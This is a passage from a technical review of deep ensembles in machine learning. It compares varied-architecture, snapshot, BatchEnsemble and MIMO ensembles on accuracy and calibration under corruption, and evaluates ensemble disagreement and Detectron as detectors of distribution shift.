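Ensembles with varied architectures had the lowest error on both clean and corrupted images, by a wider margin on the corrupted ones. Their calibration was also at least competitive for most strengths of corruption, with an ECE up to 40% lower than the baselines' on CIFAR-10. Anchoring, contrary to its purpose, made the members disagree less than ordinary DARTS seeds did, and the ensemble had a higher error even though its members had a much better NLL.

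The corruption results favour the new method for a reason unrelated to variety. Zaidi and colleagues chose its final members using corrupted validation images. The corruption types differed from those in the test, but this selection could still favour networks that handle damaged images well in general. The random-search baseline was selected the same way, unlike DARTS and AmoebaNet, so it is the fairest comparison in the table.

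A second set of experiments measured how much this helps, using ensembles of three networks from a public catalogue of 15,625 small trained architectures. Under the strongest corruption of CIFAR-10, a seed ensemble of the architecture with the best validation loss had an error of 46.3%. Choosing the single architecture using corrupted validation images instead reduced the error to 37.1%, and also varying the architecture between members reduced it to about 33%. Roughly two thirds of the improvement came from the choice of validation data. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the seed ensemble of the best architecture was the most accurate, with an error of 7.2% against 7.6% or more for the ensembles with varied architectures.

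### Better members or greater difference

For the Brier score, the two sources of improvement separate exactly. An ensemble's score is its members' mean score minus the variance $V$ of their predictions, so for ensembles A and B,

$$\text{Brier}_A-\text{Brier}_B=\underbrace{(\bar B_A-\bar B_B)}_{\text{better members}}+\underbrace{(V_B-V_A)}_{\text{greater difference}},$$

where $\bar B$ is the members' mean score. B is the better ensemble if the sum is positive.

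The formula also shows when a weaker member improves the ensemble. Suppose two networks trained from different seeds each have a Brier score of 0.30, and the variance between them is 0.04. Their ensemble scores 0.26. If a network with a different architecture replaces the second one, scoring 0.34 but raising the variance to 0.08, the mean score of the members worsens to 0.32 but the ensemble's score improves to 0.24. In an ensemble of $M$, a replacement that scores worse by $\delta$ raises the mean by $\delta/M$, so it improves the ensemble if it adds more than $\delta/M$ to the variance.

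Zaidi and colleagues instead report the members' mean NLL and disagreement, which allow a rougher version of the same analysis. Members with varied architectures were individually worse than members that shared the random-search architecture and differed only in seed, but they disagreed more, so the ensemble's gain came from that disagreement. Compared with AmoebaNet members that differed only in seed, the varied members disagreed by the same amount and had a better mean NLL, so the gain more likely came from better members. Varied ensembles can therefore beat seed ensembles for different reasons, depending on the baseline.

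Some experimental designs control for one of the two sources:

- Zaidi and colleagues trained many seeds of one architecture on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and let the greedy selection choose among them. This helped the seed ensembles but did not close the gap. With 400 trained networks on each side, the varied architectures still had the better NLL, so selection alone did not explain their advantage.
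- Wenzel and colleagues chose members from one pool either greedily or by taking the networks with the best individual scores. The greedy ensembles were more accurate. Since the other ensembles had the strongest members on held-out data, the advantage must have come from how well the greedy members complemented one another.
- Abe and colleagues held member quality roughly constant by building each mixed ensemble from networks of similar accuracy, and those ensembles stayed on the accuracy line.

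The fold study compares member quality only indirectly, and an ensemble built from whatever networks an engineer has at hand controls for nothing.

### Different training methods

Networks can differ more deeply if they are trained with different objectives, such as classifying labelled photographs or matching pictures with captions. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that networks trained with different objectives on different large datasets make uncorrelated errors, which makes their ensembles more accurate. The networks specialise in different parts of the data. Two such networks share some learned features, but each also has features the other lacks, and combining the two sets improves performance on further tasks.

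A weaker member can also help by specialising. Suppose one network is right on 85% of photographs and 40% of sketches, and another on 75% of photographs and 70% of sketches. If the test set is almost all photographs, the second network has lower overall accuracy. It can still correct many of the first one's errors on sketches, provided it is confident there and the first is not. This matters under shift because sketches may be more common in use than in the test set.

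However, the study does not separate the effect of averaging from the effect of additional data. Networks trained on different datasets have together seen more data than any one of them, and Taori and colleagues found that training on much more data was the main exception to the accuracy line. An ensemble that includes a network trained on much more data may be robust because of that data rather than averaging. Separating the two effects would require comparing the ensemble with a single network trained on the combined datasets.

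### When forced disagreement does harm

Ensemble members can be trained to disagree, for example by adding a term to the loss that is lower when they differ. Abe and colleagues found in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) that this can harm ensembles of high-capacity networks.

This happens because such networks are already right on most inputs. Suppose five members each give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.98. Their variance is zero and the ensemble's Brier score is 0.0008. The members can disagree substantially only if at least one makes a worse prediction. If one member's probability drops to 0.5, the variance rises to 0.074, but the ensemble's score worsens to 0.027 because the members' mean score worsens by more than the variance grows.

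The same reward for disagreement helps on inputs that members get wrong. If all five give the correct class a probability of only 0.2, the ensemble's score is 1.28. Moving one member to 0.9 raises the variance from zero to 0.157 and improves the score to 0.87. The overall effect therefore depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common. Small networks often fail on many of their training examples, so the reward can lead members to make different errors. Large networks can fit nearly every training example, and the reward then acts almost entirely on answers that were already right.

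Zaidi and colleagues report that, in earlier work, training all members together on the ensemble's loss did worse than training them separately, especially with large networks. The ensemble's loss in effect rewards disagreement, because it equals the members' mean loss minus the gain from averaging. A member can then neglect an example that the others already predict well.

Selecting from finished networks avoids this problem. Greedy selection never makes a network worse, and it accepts a weaker one only if the ensemble improves on held-out data. Zaidi and colleagues added an explicit bonus for disagreement to the selection, which helped slightly in some cases, but only when they tuned its size. Selecting by the ensemble's loss already accounts for disagreement to the extent that it is useful.

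Members make more errors under shift, so there are more that additional disagreement could correct. Rewarding disagreement during training cannot target those errors, because the reward applies to the training images, which the members already classify correctly. Choosing members using corrupted validation images, as in Zaidi and colleagues' experiments, is more direct if the engineer can guess roughly what kind of shift to expect.

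## Experiments with cheap ensembles that share weights or training runs

Choosing members from a pool of hundreds of trained networks improves an ensemble but takes more computation. Other methods try to get the benefits of an ensemble with less computation or storage. Snapshot ensembles save training time, BatchEnsemble saves storage, and MIMO saves both storage and prediction time. In all three, the members share a training run or most of their weights, which tends to make them more alike. On corrupted images, BatchEnsemble and MIMO have achieved between a tenth and nearly all of a full ensemble's gain in NLL, depending on the dataset.

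### Snapshot ensembles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, collect all the members from one training run. Training normally starts with a high learning rate and lowers it until the network settles into a solution. Huang and colleagues then abruptly raise the rate again, so that large steps push the network out of that solution and towards another. With $T$ training steps, $M$ cycles and $L=\lceil T/M\rceil$ steps per cycle, the learning rate at step $t$ is

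$$\alpha(t)=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\pi\,\big((t-1)\bmod L\big)}{L}+1\right).$$

"Snapshot Ensembles: Train 1, Get M for Free" trains one network in cycles. In each cycle, the learning rate starts at $\alpha_0$ and falls to near zero, and a copy of the weights is then saved. A typical experiment divided 300 passes through the training data into six cycles of 50. The ensemble averages the predictions of the six saved networks. It takes one training run instead of six, but it needs as much storage and prediction time as six separately trained networks.

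On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of six snapshots of a 100-layer network had an error rate of 17.4%, compared with 19.3% for a single network trained for just as long. On ImageNet, two snapshots reduced the error from 24.0% to 23.3%, but three gave almost no improvement, probably because each cycle was too short for such a large dataset.

In one control experiment on CIFAR-100, saving six copies at regular intervals from an ordinary run without cycles didn't help, because the early copies were inaccurate and the late ones made nearly the same predictions. Fort and colleagues found the same similarity among snapshots from one run. In a second control, each cycle started from new random weights, which gave an ensemble of separate, briefly trained networks with an error of 18.4%. This method does better than snapshots only when the training budget is large.

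Huang and colleagues found that a snapshot ensemble of a smaller network did about as well as two fully trained, independent networks. They measured only error rates on ordinary test sets, not calibration or performance under shift.

### The deep ensemble equivalent

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, turned this kind of comparison into a general measure. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method is the number of independently trained networks that would perform as well. Let $\text{CLL}_m(k)$ be the average log-likelihood (the NLL without its minus sign) of method $m$ with $k$ samples, and $\text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l)$ that of an ensemble of $l$ independent networks, both after temperature scaling. Then

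$$\text{DEE}_m(k)=\min\{\,l\ge 1:\ \text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l)\ge \text{CLL}_m(k)\,\}.$$

Ashukha and colleagues interpolate between whole numbers of networks. For example, if one network has an NLL of 0.90, an ensemble of two has 0.80, and averaging 50 dropout passes gives 0.82, those passes are equivalent to 1.8 networks.

They apply temperature scaling first because the ranking of methods can otherwise depend on how overconfident each one is. To avoid setting aside training data, they split the test set in half, fit the temperature on each half and compute the scores on the other, then average the results over five random splits.

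Dropout, the Laplace approximation and variational inference scored lowest on the measure in tests of several convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. SWAG scored higher, and snapshot ensembles came closest to independent networks. Many popular methods needed dozens of samples to match a handful of independent networks.

The $1-1/l$ rule for the gain in Brier score suggests why extra samples stop helping. By that rule, a method that achieves a fraction $f$ of the largest possible gain is worth about

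$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

networks. If samples from around one solution can never achieve more than 60% of the gain, then even a thousand of them are worth only 2.5 networks. This assumes that each sample is as good as an ordinary network, and it applies to the Brier score rather than the log-likelihood, though the two were highly correlated in these experiments.

The snapshot ensembles save less training than they appear to, because Ashukha and colleagues trained for one more cycle for each snapshot. On CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots of a WideResNet matched 100 independent networks, but the researchers suspect this is because the independent networks had not trained for long enough.

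All the deep ensemble equivalent scores were measured on in-distribution data. By design, the score also excludes any miscalibration that temperature scaling can fix, but under shift an engineer has only a temperature fitted to data from before the shift. A high score is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on shifted data.

The same study also tested test-time augmentation, an ensemble method that needs no extra training. It applies one network to several randomly cropped and flipped copies of an image and averages the predictions. On ImageNet, after temperature scaling, a single network with augmentation did almost as well as an ordinary ensemble with one member per copy. Dropout, Laplace and variational inference, when combined with augmentation, did about as well as the single augmented network, so their own sampling added little.

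### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, let the members share nearly all their weights. Consider a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose weights form an $m\times n$ matrix $W$. Member $i$ has its own vector $r_i$ of $m$ numbers and vector $s_i$ of $n$ numbers, and its weights are

$$W_i=W\circ(r_i s_i^\top),$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix $r_i s_i^\top$ has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of one another. For example, with $r=(1,-1)$ and $s=(1,-1)$,

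$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, $k$ separate members need $kmn$ weights, while BatchEnsemble needs $mn+k(m+n)$. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and four members, separate networks need 1,048,576 weights and BatchEnsemble needs 266,240, which is 1.6% more than one network. The overhead is larger for small layers. A four-member BatchEnsemble of the 32-layer network that Wen and colleagues used needs 10% more parameters than a single network.

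The computer never has to build the separate matrices, because

$$W_i^\top x=\big(W^\top(x\circ r_i)\big)\circ s_i.$$

Each BatchEnsemble member multiplies the input by $r_i$, applies the shared weights $W$, and multiplies the output by $s_i$. All the members can therefore run together as one large batch. Wen and colleagues report that this made predictions three times as fast as with four separate networks. But the four members still need four multiplications by $W$, so the speedup depends on whether the hardware has spare capacity for larger batches. A later test on a different chip found no speedup.

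On CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble achieved most of the full ensemble's gain in accuracy over a single network, but little of its gain in calibration. Accuracy was 78.3% for the single network, 80.3% for BatchEnsemble and 81.0% for the full ensemble. The ECE was 0.093 for the single network, 0.089 for BatchEnsemble and 0.068 for the full ensemble. On CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble was nearly as well calibrated as the full ensemble.

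On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, BatchEnsemble was about as accurate as Monte Carlo dropout and better calibrated on average as the corruption got stronger. The two methods combined were competitive with a full ensemble.

Wen and colleagues also measured how often ensemble members predicted different classes. With all the CIFAR-10 training data, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than dropout samples but less than separate networks. With half the data or less, they disagreed about as much as separate networks. Wen and colleagues attribute this to training on a small dataset moving the weights less, so that members stay closer to their different starting points.

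### MIMO

In MIMO (multi-input multi-output), the members are parts of a single network. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, build it as follows:

1. Widen the network's first layer so that it takes $M$ images at once, and give the last layer $M$ separate outputs.
2. In training, draw $M$ images independently. Output $m$ has to classify image $m$, and the loss is the sum of the $M$ cross-entropy losses.
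3. To make a prediction, feed in $M$ copies of the same image and average the $M$ outputs.

An unrelated second image doesn't help the first output classify the first image, so the network learns to process the images separately. It has enough capacity to do this, since engineers can often remove 70–80% of a large network's connections without losing accuracy.

To check whether the subnetworks were separate, Havasi and colleagues changed one input while holding the others fixed. Nearly every internal unit responded to only one input. On CIFAR-10, the subnetworks disagreed about as much as independently trained networks. A control network with one shared input and several outputs produced nearly identical predictions, so the disagreement depends on the separate inputs.

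The network's capacity limits the number of members. Each member gets worse as more are added, and the ensemble performed best with two to four. A 50-layer network on ImageNet lacked the capacity for even two independent members, so Havasi and colleagues gave both inputs the same image 60% of the time during training. This lets the members share features but also makes them more alike.

MIMO adds 0.03% to the number of weights in a single network and almost nothing to the computation per prediction, but it takes long to train. On the CIFAR datasets, it trained for 250 passes through the data with every image repeated four times, while a single network trained for 200 ordinary passes. MIMO therefore took five times as much computation to train as a single network, which is more than an ensemble of four would take.

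The table gives the computational requirements of each ensemble as multiples of a single network's. The ensembles have four members, except for MIMO, which has three on the CIFAR datasets and two on ImageNet. The compute needed to train BatchEnsemble depends on whether every member processes every image in each pass.

| Method | Training | Stored weights | Arithmetic per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
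| Snapshot ensemble | About 1 | 4 | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1.5 to 4 | Up to 1.1 | About 4 |
| MIMO | 3 to 5 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Full ensemble | 4 | 4 | 4 |

### Corrupted images at a stated cost

Havasi and colleagues compared the methods on corrupted images and timed each on the same type of chip. They also tested a "thin" ensemble of four networks with half as many filters each, which together are about as large as one ordinary network. On ImageNet, they tested a single network with twice as many filters, which has about as many weights as the full ensemble. Tran co-wrote both this study and the original BatchEnsemble paper, so the BatchEnsemble baseline is unlikely to have been set up carelessly.

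| Dataset and method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 76.1% | 1.050 | 0.153 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble | 77.5% | 1.020 | 0.129 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, MIMO | 76.6% | 0.927 | 0.112 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, thin ensemble | 77.2% | 0.840 | 0.089 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, full ensemble | 77.9% | 0.810 | 0.087 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100, single network | 51.4% | 2.700 | 0.239 | 0.63 |
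| CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble | 54.1% | 2.490 | 0.191 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MIMO | 53.7% | 2.284 | 0.129 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, thin ensemble | 53.7% | 2.190 | 0.111 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100, full ensemble | 54.1% | 2.270 | 0.138 | 2.54 |
| ImageNet, single network | 40.5% | 3.200 | 0.105 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, BatchEnsemble | 41.8% | 3.180 | 0.110 | 2.59 |
| ImageNet, MIMO | 43.3% | 3.030 | 0.106 | 0.64 |
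| ImageNet, wide single network | 45.0% | 3.100 | 0.150 | 1.67 |
| ImageNet, full ensemble | 42.1% | 2.990 | 0.051 | 2.62 |

On CIFAR-10, MIMO achieved about half of the full ensemble's improvement in NLL over a single network, and BatchEnsemble achieved about an eighth. On CIFAR-100, MIMO achieved nearly all of the full ensemble's improvement and BatchEnsemble about half. MIMO took the same time to predict as a single network, while BatchEnsemble took as long as the full ensemble.

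Calibration results on ImageNet are much worse. The full ensemble halved the single network's ECE, but MIMO and BatchEnsemble did not reduce it. MIMO's members probably disagreed too little to lower its confidence, because they had mostly trained on the same images. MIMO was still more accurate than the single network on clean and corrupted images, which fits Abe and colleagues' finding that such implicit ensembles stay on the accuracy line. It was also more accurate on ImageNetV2 (65.7% against 64.4%), but its ECE was higher (0.084 against 0.074).

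The thin ensemble was the strongest of the efficient methods on the CIFAR datasets. It had better NLL and ECE than MIMO and BatchEnsemble on both, and better than the full ensemble on CIFAR-100, while taking about 30% more prediction time than a single network. In an earlier test by Wen and colleagues, four 14-layer networks reached 79.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images, below the 80.3% of a 32-layer BatchEnsemble. The two results may differ because Wen and colleagues made the members shallower, while Havasi and colleagues made them narrower. A later design, Packed-Ensembles, also uses thin members. It divides each layer into groups that don't exchange signals, so that several thin networks can run as one.

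The wide ImageNet network is another test of whether one large network can replace an ensemble. It was about as accurate as the full ensemble on clean images (77.9% against 77.5%) and almost three points more accurate on corrupted images. But its ECE on corrupted images was three times as high, and its NLL was worse. Choosing a single network by accuracy alone can therefore give much worse calibration under shift. Havasi and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling, which might have narrowed the gap. These results don't contradict Abe and colleagues, who predicted shifted NLL by comparing networks with the same in-distribution NLL, because the wide network already had a worse NLL on clean images.

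### The 2026 dispute over BatchEnsemble

Two studies from January 2026 reached opposite conclusions about BatchEnsemble. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* compared it with a single network and a full ensemble of four on CIFAR-10. On heavily corrupted images, ECE was 0.323 for the single network, 0.308 for BatchEnsemble and 0.206 for the full ensemble. BatchEnsemble's accuracy of 54.7% was about the same as the single network's. The disagreement $D(x)$ averaged 0.008 for BatchEnsemble and 0.176 for the full ensemble. BatchEnsemble's savings in training time were modest because every member saw every image. It took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the full ensemble and 15 for a single network.

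The same study trained a small fully connected network on MNIST to examine the members directly. BatchEnsemble's members almost always predicted the same class on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Their weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction, unlike those of separately trained networks.

The study also gives a theoretical reason. Dividing one BatchEnsemble member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a rank-one matrix, and almost no pair of separately trained networks has this property. BatchEnsemble can therefore reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations available to a full ensemble. This does not show that its members must behave alike, because even a small set of weight combinations can contain very different functions, so the MNIST measurements are better evidence.

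The study attributes Wen and colleagues' better results largely to their wider and deeper networks and longer training. Havasi and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this explanation. They also used a large network, a WideResNet-28-10, but BatchEnsemble achieved only an eighth of the full ensemble's gain in NLL on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with about a fifth in the 2026 test with a smaller network. A larger network alone therefore does not seem to make BatchEnsemble work on CIFAR-10.

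Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion with tabular data and time series. Their tasks included predicting income from census records, house prices in California and monthly electricity production. To create a shift in the tabular data, they took two influential features and moved every example in the lowest or highest 2.5% of either one from the training data to the test set. By their formula, these examples make up about half of the test set, so scores on the shifted test set still partly reflect ordinary data.

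BatchEnsemble matched or beat the full ensemble on most measures. It had the best accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE on the shifted income data, and the lowest forecasting error on both time series. On the shifted house prices, the root mean squared error (with prices scaled from 0 to 1) was about 0.18 for both kinds of ensemble, compared with 0.54 for a single network and for dropout.

| | Image study | Table and time-series study |
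|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 and MNIST | Five tables and two time series, with 397 to 48,842 examples |
| Networks | 18-layer convolutional network, small fully connected network | Two hidden layers of 32 units, small recurrent network |
| Members | 4 | 10 |
| Shift | Corrupted images | Extreme feature values, later dates |
| Starting values of $r_i$ and $s_i$ | Normal, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 | Randomly $+1$ or $-1$ |
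| Share of parameters specific to members | Under 0.5% on CIFAR-10 | About 40–60% |

Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks make it hard for BatchEnsemble's members to differ because these networks apply the same weights at every position in an image. In the image study, a version with separate rank-one factors for each convolutional filter raised disagreement on corrupted images from 0.008 to 0.039, still far below the full ensemble's 0.176, and reduced accuracy to 52.1%. Blørstad and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis cannot explain the MNIST result, since that network had no convolutions.

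Part of the conflict may come from the choice of tasks, because it is easy to match a full ensemble where ensembling barely helps. All the methods had similar accuracy on the breast-cancer and phoneme datasets. Blørstad and colleagues also count two methods as tied if their ranges of one standard error overlap, which is a lenient rule with five runs each. The full ensembles' disagreement on the three shifted classification tasks was only 0.009 to 0.031, much lower than on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The California house-price results are stronger evidence, since a single network did much worse there.

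BatchEnsemble's members also had much more freedom to differ in the second study. On the California data, one network has 1,410 parameters and a BatchEnsemble of ten has 3,704, so about 60% of its parameters belong to individual members. That share is less than 0.5% in the 18-layer network and under 10% in the MNIST network, whose first layer is large. This difference could explain both the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results.

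A further difference is how the members start. If two members' vectors have random signs, their weights start at right angles on average, with a cosine similarity of 0. With the normal distribution in the image study, the expected similarity is about

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+0.5^2}\right)^2=0.64,$$

so the members already resemble one another before training. Training then made them almost identical on MNIST. Neither study compares the two kinds of starting values on the same task, so it is unclear how much this matters.

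Dataset size may matter too, as Wen and colleagues' experiments with reduced training data suggest. Blørstad and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On the shifted versions of the two classification tables with fewer than 6,000 examples, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than the full ensemble's. On the income table, with almost 49,000 examples, they disagreed less than a third as much as the full ensemble's. On the shifted California data, with about 21,000 examples, the variance between the members' predictions was 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the full ensemble. CIFAR-10 and MNIST are at least as large as the income table, so this explanation predicts low disagreement there.

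Lower disagreement did not hurt BatchEnsemble on the California data. A well-calibrated regression model has an average predicted variance equal to its mean squared error. Both ensembles had a mean squared error of about 0.03, but BatchEnsemble's average predicted variance was 0.111 and the full ensemble's was 0.417. Both were therefore underconfident on average, the full ensemble much more so. A few extreme inputs may account for much of the excess variance.

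For image classifiers trained on tens of thousands of examples, the evidence favours the sceptical study. That study and Havasi and colleagues both found that BatchEnsemble captured little of a full ensemble's benefit on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. BatchEnsemble may be a good substitute for small networks on small tabular datasets, but it would save little storage there, because a full ensemble of ten such networks has only 13,000 to 46,000 parameters.

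## Tests of disagreement as a signal of shift

Ensemble members usually disagree more on shifted data than on in-distribution data, and measuring their disagreement requires no labels. A hospital that replaces its scanner could measure it on the first day, before learning which diagnoses were right. The hospital could use the result to choose scans for a radiologist to review, to detect that the scans as a group have changed, or to estimate how many diagnoses are wrong. Disagreement is less reliable for all three uses than its rise under shift suggests. On single inputs it adds little to the members' own uncertainty, and an error rate estimated from it can be far too low.

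### The same average with different disagreement

The usual disagreement scores are the variance $V(x)$ of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes, and the entropy difference $D(x)$, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy. Both are zero if all members predict the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

Suppose an ensemble of two models reads two chest scans. On scan A, both models give pneumonia a probability of 0.70. On scan B, one gives 0.95 and the other 0.45.

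| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of pneumonia | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic uncertainty $U$ of the average | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Members' average $U$ | 0.42 | 0.295 |
| Variance $V$ | 0 | 0.125 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Members' average entropy | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Entropy difference $D$ | 0 | 0.17 |

A rule based on the ensemble's confidence treats the two scans alike. The usual interpretation is that scan A is ambiguous, so more training data would not help, while the training data did not settle the answer for scan B. If so, disagreement should be higher on unfamiliar scans than on familiar scans where the individual members are just as uncertain.

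### Flagging single inputs

Abe and colleagues tested this prediction. They trained five-member ensembles for each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures, and calculated $V$ and the members' average $U$ for every image in the original and shifted test sets. They then compared $V$ between original and shifted images with about the same average $U$.

Disagreement $V$ was higher on the shifted images, as earlier studies had found, but the difference nearly disappeared after controlling for member uncertainty. At each level of member uncertainty, five WideResNets disagreed about as much on CIFAR-10 as on CINIC-10, and five AlexNets (an early ImageNet network) about as much on ImageNet as on ImageNetV2. The other ensembles and test sets gave similar results.

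Both results can hold because a shift makes more images uncertain. Suppose that clear images have an average $U$ of 0.1 and a variance of 0.02, and unclear images an average $U$ of 0.5 and a variance of 0.10. If a shift raises the share of unclear images from 10% to 40%, the mean variance almost doubles, from 0.028 to 0.052, even though members disagree no more on an unclear shifted image than on an unclear in-distribution one.

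If the distribution of $V$ at each level of $U$ were exactly the same on shifted and unshifted data, someone who knew the members' average uncertainty $U$ would learn nothing more from $V$ about whether an image was shifted. This counts against treating disagreement as a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs, and against equating it with epistemic uncertainty. It matters in active learning, where an engineer chooses which images to pay people to label. The images with the highest $V$ will mostly be ones that the members are individually uncertain about, and some of those may be too blurred for anyone to label.

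Despite this result, an ensemble's total uncertainty rises on shifted data, and $V$ is exactly the gain in Brier score from averaging. The test also doesn't rule out that disagreement could help separate right from wrong answers among equally uncertain images, because it only compared original images with shifted ones. The shifted test sets contained only known classes, so the result may not extend to unknown-class data.

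In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well different scores separate CIFAR-10 test images from unknown-class data (house numbers, 50 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 and random noise). The table reports AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
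|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network's confidence | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Variance of an ensemble of five | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| ODIN | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.958 | 0.887 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| GOEN | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

ODIN alters the image slightly and applies a very high temperature before taking the network's confidence. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image to similar training images, measured in the network's internal features. Both outperform the ensemble on average only because they detect noise so well, and the ensemble did better on the two sets of real photographs.

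GOEN, Ray's own method, uses a small extra network to combine a measure of distance from the training classes with the main network's entropy. Ray trained the extra network on noise and on other house-number images, so the CIFAR-100 column is the fairest test. GOEN's lead over the ensemble is much smaller there.

This is weak evidence about how detectors rank in general. Ray's ordinary network classified only 87% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% for the ensemble, and averaging rarely improves accuracy that much. A single network of the same 18-layer design reached 94% in another 2026 study. Ray's network probably stopped training too early, which would also have worsened the results of ODIN and the nearest-neighbour score, since both used that network.

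Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, dispense with the ensemble. They start from one trained network and add a constant $t$ to the raw score of class $k$, raising or lowering it until the likelihood of the training data falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. The two limits for $t$ give a range of plausible probabilities for that class. If the network's own probability is $p_k$, the shifted one is

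$$\frac{p_k e^{t}}{p_k e^{t}+1-p_k}.$$

If $e^t$ can vary from ½ to 2, for example, a probability of 0.95 becomes a range from 0.90 to 0.97, and 0.70 becomes a range from 0.54 to 0.82. The limits on $e^t$ are the same for every input, so two inputs with the same predicted probabilities always get the same ranges. The method therefore cannot distinguish scan A from scan B, as an ensemble can. Hofman and colleagues nevertheless report competitive detection of out-of-distribution inputs with orders of magnitude less computation. We would expect this if a single network's predictions already contain most of the signal.

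### Detecting that a batch has shifted

A single scan provides little evidence that a scanner has changed, but fifty scans together may provide enough. The simplest test checks whether an ensemble's members disagree more on the new batch than on batches from the original distribution. This test may miss a shift because nothing in ordinary training encourages members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

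Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, instead train new classifiers to disagree with the deployed one. Their method, called Detectron, works as follows:

1. Take the deployed classifier $f$, its labelled training data $P$ and a batch $Q$ of $n$ unlabelled new inputs.
2. Train a copy of $f$ to stay correct on $P$ but to give a different answer from $f$ on as much of $Q$ as possible.
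3. Set aside the inputs on which the copy now differs from $f$, and train another copy on the rest. Stop after at most five copies, and record the share of $Q$ on which any copy differed.
4. Run the same procedure 100 times on batches of $n$ unseen inputs from the original distribution. Raise an alarm if the share for $Q$ is higher than in 95% of these runs.

The copies must learn to disagree only where this does not conflict with the training data. If $g_c(x)$ is a copy's probability for class $c$ out of $K$, the loss on a new input is

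$$\tilde\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\log g_c(x),$$

which is smallest when the copy gives no probability to $f$'s answer and spreads it evenly over the other classes. Ginsberg and colleagues add this to the ordinary cross-entropy on $P$, multiplied by $\lambda=1/(n+1)$. Disagreeing on all $n$ new inputs is then worth $n/(n+1)$, slightly less than getting one more training example right. They also stop training a copy if its performance on held-out data falls by more than 5%.

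The reasoning is that a copy cannot easily change its answer on an input that resembles the training data without also getting similar training examples wrong. On an unfamiliar input, the training data do not prevent this change. Ginsberg and colleagues prove a version of the test valid for inputs that the copies have not trained on. That version would require splitting the batch, so Detectron measures disagreement on the same inputs that the copies trained on. It does the same for the ordinary batches to keep the comparison fair.

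Ginsberg and colleagues evaluated Detectron on CIFAR-10.1, the Camelyon17 tumour slides from a new hospital, and heart-disease records from several countries. The table gives the percentage of 100 shifted batches that each test detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. The entropy versions use the entropy of the averaged predictions instead of counting disagreements.

| Data | Batch size | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, entropy | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
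|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23 | 33 | 37 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 40 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74 | 68 | 83 | 92 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 97 | 97 |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 11 | 26 | 100 | 100 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 13 | 82 | 96 | 100 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 2 | 13 | 24 | 45 |
| Heart disease | 20 | 0 | 32 | 57 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 32 | 64 | 82 | 100 |

On Camelyon17, disagreement within an ordinary ensemble detected the new hospital in only 13% of batches of 50 slides, not far above the false-alarm rate, while Detectron detected it in 97% of batches of ten. With 50 slides, the ensemble's entropy detected the shift much more often than its disagreement did. Entropy also includes the members' individual uncertainty, which must have provided most of the ensemble's signal, as the results of Abe and colleagues would suggest. On CIFAR-10.1, disagreement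 and entropy were about equally useful.

Ensembles are more competitive when batches are larger. On the heart-disease records, they caught up with Detectron at 100 patients, though Detectron used boosted decision trees there and the ensembles were small neural networks.

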